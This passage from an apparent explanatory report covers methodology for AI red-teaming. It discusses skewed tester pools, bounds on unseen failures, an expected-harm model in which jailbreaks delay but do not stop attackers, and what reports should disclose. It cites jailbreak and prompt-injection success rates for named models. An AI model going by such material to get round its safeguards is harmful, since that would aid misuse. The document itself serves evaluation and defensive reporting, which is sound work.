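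The method also assumes that observations are independent, but contestants repeat attacks that have worked. If the experts had reused each of their 12 one-off attacks once, no flaw would have a count of one, and the estimated chance of finding a new kind would drop to zero, even though nobody had learned anything about the remaining flaws. Rewards for novelty raise the estimate instead. *Agents of Chaos* presents 16 cases chosen to illustrate different failures. A collection like this would contain almost nothing but one-off findings and give an estimate near 100%. The organiser therefore needs the full log, including repeats.

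Someone also has to decide when two failures are of the same kind. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) uses software that compares written descriptions of failures and counts one as new if it isn't similar enough to any earlier one. The paper's bound on the chance of an unseen failure is "anytime-valid", so testers can check it as often as they like and stop whenever they choose. An ordinary 95% bound doesn't allow this, because someone who keeps checking will eventually get a misleading result. In the paper's experiments, the bound held even when one session contained several kinds of failure.

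That is the most direct application of the idea to AI testing so far. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas used only synthetic data, and none of the red-team contests described earlier reported such an estimate. Even a valid bound would apply only to the people and tasks in the test, so it wouldn't correct for a pool full of experts.

### How large would the expert share have to be?

When nobody knows the expert share, an organiser can still work out what share would change the decision, which is a form of sensitivity analysis. Suppose a company will release the chatbot from the invented exercise only if fewer than 5% of attacks succeed. The overall rate is 3% plus 27 percentage points times the expert share, so it reaches 5% when the share is 2 ÷ 27, or about 7.4%. The company can therefore release the chatbot if it is confident that experts make less than 7.4% of attacks, even if it doesn't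 know whether they make 1% or 2%.

The novices' rate is uncertain too, and it has a large effect on the answer:

| Novices' true success rate | Expert share at which the overall rate reaches 5% |
|---|---|
| 0.6% (lower end of the interval) | 15% |
| 1.5% | 12.3% |
| 3% (measured rate) | 7.4% |
| 4.5% | 2.0% |
| 8.5% (upper end of the interval) | None, because the rate is above 5% without any experts |

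The last row shows that this exercise can't justify a release, no matter how rare experts are. The company would learn more from another few hundred attempts by novices than from a better estimate of the expert share.

Sensitivity analysis can also cover self-selection. The organiser might ask how much worse than other novices the recruited ones would have to be before the decision changed. At an expert share of 1%, the overall rate reaches 5% if novices in general succeed on about 4.7% of attempts, which is 1.6 times the measured rate. The organiser would then have to judge whether a gap that large is plausible. Meng suggests basing such judgements on past studies where the true answer later became known, as he did for elections, but red-teaming doesn't have a comparable record yet.

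The calculation takes a few minutes once an organiser has each group's success rate, but none of the exercises described so far reported a break-even share. The calculation covers only the uncertainties the organiser thought to include, so a company that varies the expert share from 1% to 10% will learn nothing about a third group it forgot.

### From expert effort to expected harm

For severe misuse, Clymer and colleagues propose a different way to draw conclusions about real attackers from a skewed pool of testers. Their safety case, described earlier, combines the red team's hours of effort with an assumed distribution of how long real attackers would persist.

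The expected harm in a year is

*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*,

where *a* is the number of people who try, *D* is the harm from each success, *f*(*t*) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend, and *p*(*t*) is the chance that someone who spends time *t* succeeds. The developer calculates *R* with the safeguarded assistant and again with no assistant, and the difference is the harm the assistant adds. (The printed equation for the case without an assistant uses the success curve for an unrestricted one, apparently by mistake.) Specialists estimate *a*, *D*, *f* and the success curves for attackers with no assistant and with an unrestricted one.

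The red team's results enter through the remaining curve. Suppose an attacker could put *Q* useful questions a day to an unrestricted assistant, so that *r* questions take *r* ÷ *Q* days. If getting past the safeguards for those questions takes a further *E*(*r*) days, then

*p* with safeguards at (*r* ÷ *Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p* without safeguards at (*r* ÷ *Q*).

In other words, the attacker makes the same progress, only later. If the red team finds that every day of useful questions costs another day and a half of evasion, everything takes 2.5 times as long. An attacker who spends 100 days then gets as far as one with an unrestricted assistant would in 40 days. The table uses this delay with invented success rates:

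| Time spent | Success with no assistant | Success with an unrestricted assistant | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 days | 0.1% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 100 days | 0.5% | 4% | 1% |
| 250 days | 2% | 10% | 4% |

Suppose that 70% of attackers give up after 40 days, 25% after 100 and 5% after 250. Out of 100 attackers, the expected number of successes is about 0.3 without the assistant and 0.6 with the safeguarded assistant, so the assistant adds 0.3. If attackers are more patient, with shares of 40%, 40% and 20%, the assistant adds 0.64. The red team's data are the same in both cases, but the estimate of added harm more than doubles because of an assumption about people nobody has observed.

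This approach can use a skewed pool because the skew is deliberate. The hypothetical developer hires contractors for their skill at evading safeguards, drops those who do much worse than the others, and lets testers tackle the easiest questions first. Each choice would distort an estimate of how often ordinary people succeed. Here all three shorten the measured delay, which makes the result conservative, although Clymer and colleagues warn that overly conservative evaluations risk "crying wolf".

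The model depends on further assumptions, some of which Clymer and colleagues acknowledge are false, although they say all of them can be made conservative. For example, it assumes that attempts are independent and that a fixed number of people try each year. A jailbreak that spreads online could violate both assumptions by helping many attackers at once and attracting new ones. In a simulation with example parameters, the estimated risk crossed the developer's threshold three months after a universal jailbreak appeared. The developer allows itself one month to respond, so it would have enough time, but the simulation assumes that the jailbreak attracts no extra attackers. The approach also suits only harms that take weeks of work and many questions, because the developer couldn't react in time if a few answers were enough.

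Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer and call their calculation a "toy model" with highly uncertain parameters. Sharma and colleagues used a model to relate real red-team results, from Anthropic's bug bounty, to real-world harm, but they present it as an illustration, not a precise estimate. The bounty doesn't show how much longer a complete answer would have taken, which is the information that matters most in such a model. Participants earned money as soon as an answer had half the detail an unrestricted model would give, so they had little reason to keep going.

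## What should a red-team report disclose?

Readers can check a success rate, or correct it for a skewed pool, only if the organisers publish enough about who attacked what. How much is enough depends on the claim. To support an existence claim, organisers need to give the version of the system, the attack, the rule for judging the response and the number of times the attack worked when someone repeated it. A rate needs much more:

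| What to disclose | Misreading it prevents |
|---|---|
| Target population | Taking a success rate among contestants for the failure rate among customers |
| How testers were recruited, screened and paid | Treating prize-hunters or volunteers as a cross-section of the public |
| Testers' skill, measured on a common task | Taking labels such as "expert" and "non-expert" at face value |
| Instructions and rules | Blaming the system for a difference that comes from what testers looked for |
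| Attempts and successes per tester | Mistaking the work of a few persistent people for the work of the whole pool |
| Attempts and successes per system | Mistaking the most-tested system for the weakest |
| Failed and abandoned attempts | Reading a number of findings as a frequency |
| Stopping rules | Comparing success within 100 tries with success on the first |
| The judge and its error rates | Counting false alarms as failures, or mistaking a new judge for a safer system |

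The number of failed attempts is the most useful disclosure for telling the two kinds of claim apart, because readers can't calculate a success rate without knowing the total number of attempts. The US Department of Defense pilot reported 800 vulnerabilities. If each came from a separate successful attempt, the success rate would be 80% with 1,000 attempts and 0.8% with 100,000.

Some of these items take only a sentence. Kennedy and colleagues, for example, state who could enrol in the red-teaming part of NIST's ARIA pilot. They also explain that participants tried to produce as many violations as possible, so readers know that the number of violations does not predict how often they occur in ordinary use.

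### Why the instructions belong in the report

A red-team report should include the instructions given to testers, which are easy to leave out because they look like an administrative detail. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 exercises and attack methods, 38 with human testers and 190 automated, and found 13 ways in which the instructions differed. Some organisers only asked testers to make the AI behave badly, while others supplied definitions of each harm, rules of engagement or worked examples. Time limits for human testers ranged from 30 minutes to two weeks.

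To see whether such differences affect the results, Feffer and colleagues ran 22,500 simulated attacks in which, for each target, only the instructions varied. They took the instructions from five real exercises with human testers and had a language model rewrite them for three kinds of harm (to people's autonomy, bodies or minds) at three levels of specificity. For bodily harm, the least specific version mentioned physical harm in general, the middle one mentioned loss of life, and the most specific added the example of making the poison ricin at home.

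This produced 45 sets of instructions. GLM-4.7-Flash wrote 100 attacks from each set and refined them against five models with downloadable weights. Gemini 3.8 Flash judged the responses. Some runs failed for technical reasons, which left 20,812 usable results.

| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Specificity of the harm | Low 18.3%, medium 16.1%, high 17.3% |
| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
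| Examples | With 21.7%, without 14.4% |
| Definitions of harm | With 15.1%, without 18.7% |

All four features had statistically significant effects in the main analysis, but the effect of specificity depended on the type of harm. The most specific instructions gave the lowest success rates for harm to autonomy (15.3%, against 19.2% for the least specific) and for physical harm (12.5%, against 14.6%). They gave the highest rate for psychological harm (22.7%). Feffer and colleagues suggest that naming a heavily guarded subject such as ricin triggers refusals that a vaguer request would avoid.

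The large number of attacks makes the evidence on examples and definitions look stronger than it is. Feffer and colleagues deliberately varied only the kind of harm and its specificity. The examples and definitions came with the five original texts, two of which had examples. Any other difference between those two texts and the other three could explain the gap, and thousands more attacks using the same five texts wouldn't rule that out.

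In a replication with a stronger attacking model, the significance of two effects depended on the analysis. When the main tests allowed for differences between the five texts, they no longer found significant effects of examples (*p* = 0.08) or definitions (*p* = 0.18). Both effects became significant when Feffer and colleagues removed that allowance, but the analysis then treats attacks based on the same text as if they were unrelated. Specificity and length had significant effects in both analyses.

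Feffer and colleagues also conclude that the instructions matter nearly as much as the choice of model. A typical change in the kind of harm multiplied the odds of a successful attack by about 1.24, and a typical change of target model by about 1.31. But this holds only for the five original targets, which were similarly easy to attack. After the researchers added a much more robust commercial model, the multiplier for a change of target works out to about 5.7.

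All the attackers were language models, so none of these percentages can be applied to people. Feffer and colleagues say that simulations can't replace research with human participants. An effect could even reverse with human testers. For example, Feffer and colleagues suggest that definitions lower the success rate because a formal description of a harm may make the attacking model refuse. Human testers have no safety training, and a definition might help them by making clear what counts as a success. People also bring their own tricks, lose interest and respond to pay.

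Instructions are still likely to affect human testers' results. Google's *STAR* study showed that instructions can steer people towards particular topics, although it didn't test whether different instructions change how often people succeed. Organisers should therefore publish the instructions. If the wording is too sensitive, Feffer and colleagues recommend describing features such as its length, specificity and use of examples.

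### Questions to ask and numbers to publish

An earlier survey, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), covered six exercises and 104 research papers and found no agreed standard for what to report. It therefore proposed a bank of questions for organisers to consider before, during and after an exercise. The questions cover the system version, the threat model, the time and computing power available, the instructions, who may read the results and who will fix the flaws. Several concern the testers, including why the organisers chose them, how expertise is distributed among them, what their incentives are and what they might overlook.

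The question bank is a good guide to planning, but it doesn't cover how many attempts testers made, so an organiser could answer every question and still leave readers unable to calculate a success rate. The survey's suggested minimum for reports also omits the number of attempts. It consists of the resources used, whether the exercise met its goals, the fixes that followed and any other tests of the system. Feffer and colleagues also recommend naming the important risks that the team knowingly left untested, so that readers don't assume testers checked an unmentioned risk and found no problem.

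The first recommendation in CSET (2025) is to state what a red-team exercise is supposed to measure. The recommendations came from a December 2024 workshop with participants from universities, government and companies. CSET describes red-team results as a snapshot under specific conditions and warns that testers may not represent the group of interest, whether ordinary users or highly skilled attackers.

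If the aim is to test safeguards, CSET suggests also attacking a version of the model without them. If testers succeed on 5% of attempts against the protected version and 50% against the unprotected one, the safeguards prevent nine-tenths of the successes. If the unprotected rate is only 6%, the safeguards prevent about a sixth, and most of the apparent safety comes from the difficulty of the task or the weakness of the testers.

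CSET also recommends testing both whole systems and isolated models, repeating the tests as systems change, and using limited releases to learn how ordinary people behave. It wants companies to disclose enough for outsiders to assess an exercise, and a body such as NIST to collect best practices. Legal liability could encourage better testing, but CSET doubts it would necessarily make companies more open. These proposals leave organisers to decide which numbers to publish.

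*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) provides a more detailed reporting checklist for a different kind of test, in which developers measure a model's chemical and biological knowledge with a fixed set of questions. The checklist covers the number of questions, the uncertainty of the result, the agreement between graders, how any human comparison group was recruited, and what result would have changed the developer's conclusion. Most of this would suit red-teaming, with attempts per tester and stopping rules added. Outsiders can also apply such a checklist, as *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) did with three model reports from spring 2025.

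### What developers and contest organisers disclose

Developers usually publish a new model's safety results in a system card, a document released with the model. According to VentureBeat, the card for OpenAI's GPT-5 described more than 5,000 hours of red-teaming by over 400 external testers. That averages about 12 hours per person, but readers would also need the number of attempts to calculate a success rate, and the distribution of hours to see whether a few people did most of the work. VentureBeat also found that the card for GPT-5.2 didn't show how success rates changed with repeated attempts, and that Google's card for Gemini 3 gave improvements over earlier models without absolute success rates. Without absolute rates, readers can't tell whether a rate that halved fell from 80% to 40% or from 2% to 1%.

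Results for Anthropic's models show why the number of attempts matters. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a Gray Swan test in which attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, a 4.7% success rate would rise to 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The measured rate rises more slowly, probably because some tasks are much harder than others, so a reader who knew only the single-attempt rate couldn't work out the rate for 100 attempts.

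Leaving out the number of attempts can also make a newer model look worse. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives attack success rates from a Gray Swan test of 5.5% for Opus 4.8 and 2.0% for Opus 5. Opus 4.8 seems slightly weaker than the older Opus 4.5, which had a rate of 4.7%, but the newer figures allow 15 attempts and the older one allows only one. Even with equal numbers of attempts, a fair comparison would require the same or equivalent attacks.

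The source of the attacks can matter as much as their number. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's safety overview for Astra describes one kind of test that repeats jailbreaks found in earlier testing and another that uses new automated attacks. Jailbreaks collected because they worked on an older model tend to make its successor look better, even if the successor has just as many weaknesses. Developers should therefore report separate rates for old and new attacks, and for attacks by people and by software.

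Contest organisers have sometimes disclosed more. For the 2026 competition on indirect prompt injection, Dziemian and colleagues published the number of participants, the prize money, the attempts and successes for each model, and the share of activity from the 50 most active participants. Readers can use these figures to check much of the analysis, although they can't tell whether the same people attacked each model. For its 2024 exercise in Singapore, IMDA reported success rates only for responses that participants flagged, and *Agents of Chaos* doesn't list attempts per agent.

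The 2026 review of instructions by Feffer and colleagues gives a rough idea of what human red-teaming exercises disclose. Its appendix sorts 19 of the 38 human exercises by number of testers, 15 by expertise, 14 by incentives and nine by duration. These counts leave out some published information, such as the number of testers in Anthropic's bug bounty, which Sharma and colleagues reported.

### One exercise, two summaries

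A company or journalist could summarise the invented 500-attempt exercise in a headline:

> One in four attacks on chatbot succeeds, 500-attempt test finds

The figure is calculated correctly, but the experts made 80% of the attempts and had 98% of the successes. Most readers would assume the figure applied to attackers in general, or even to ordinary customers.

A sound summary needs some details that the example has lacked so far, such as the number of testers and their task. With those added, it could read:

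> Twenty professional testers and ten customers tried to make version 2 of the chatbot reveal another customer's data. The company invited 50 customers at random, and ten agreed to take part. A screening task confirmed the difference in skill between the groups. Everyone received a flat fee and the same instructions, which are attached. Each professional made 20 attempts and each customer made ten, whether or not they succeeded. Two reviewers read every response. Professionals succeeded in 120 of 400 attempts (30%) and customers in three of 100 (3%), for a raw success rate of 24.6%. If professionals make 1% of real attacks, the weighted rate is 3.3%, with a 95% interval of about 0.4% to 15%. If they make 10%, the weighted rate is 5.7%. The shares of 1% and 10% are guesses, and both weighted rates assume that the testers resemble other attackers of similar skill and that no other group matters.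 The interval also assumes a within-person correlation of 0.2. The test did not measure how often the chatbot reveals data by accident.

The interval is wider than the 0.9% to 8.7% calculated earlier because it accounts for the similarity between attempts by the same person. A table listing each tester's successes under a code number would let readers check the assumed correlation. A headline could leave out these details and still be accurate: "Professionals broke chatbot in 30% of attempts, customers in 3%."

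### Attackers, testers and costs

The main objection to disclosure is that it may help attackers. This is a serious concern for the text of a working attack, but most items in the list are counts and descriptions of people. The attack itself can stay private until the developer has fixed the flaw. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) recommends that AI red teams adopt this practice from cybersecurity, where it is called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The paper also suggests that the red team and the developer agree in advance on what the team will deliver, including reports and demonstrations.

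Some attacks may be too dangerous to publish even after a fix. McCaslin and colleagues propose that developers show such sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and publish its statement. In red-teaming, that body could repeat the attack and confirm the counts. Attackers could still use success rates by system to identify the weakest product, so organisers may need to delay those figures or temporarily replace product names with codes.

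Disclosure could also expose the testers. In a contest with a public leaderboard, anyone could identify a person who made an unusually large number of attempts, even if the published data had no names. If the full table is too revealing, organisers can instead publish the pooled success rate, the average rate per person, the size-biased mean number of attempts and the within-person correlation. Readers can estimate the design effect from the last two.

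Organisers who want to release more can first test whether outsiders could identify anyone. *Putting Privacy to the Test* (2026) describes researchers who tried to identify participants in their own anonymised data from a study of experts. They blocked the most promising methods they found, while keeping the data useful for checking the study's results. They warn that such a test can't find every weakness, and say that participants should ideally know about it and consent beforehand.

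The objection about cost is harder to assess because organisers rarely publish their costs. The 2024 survey by Feffer and colleagues covers six exercises, none with a complete cost figure. Software can usually log attempts automatically, so much of the extra cost comes from measuring skill and judging the attempts that nobody reported as successful. In the bank's design described earlier, a half-hour screening task for 402 people at $20 an hour would cost about $4,000 of the $32,200 total. Writing up the results need not take long, since McCaslin and colleagues provide a three-page template for their checklist.

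A small team that only wants to show that a failure is possible doesn't need to measure tester skill or the target population. It can write "not measured" for both, publish a reproduced example of the failure, and leave out the failure rate.
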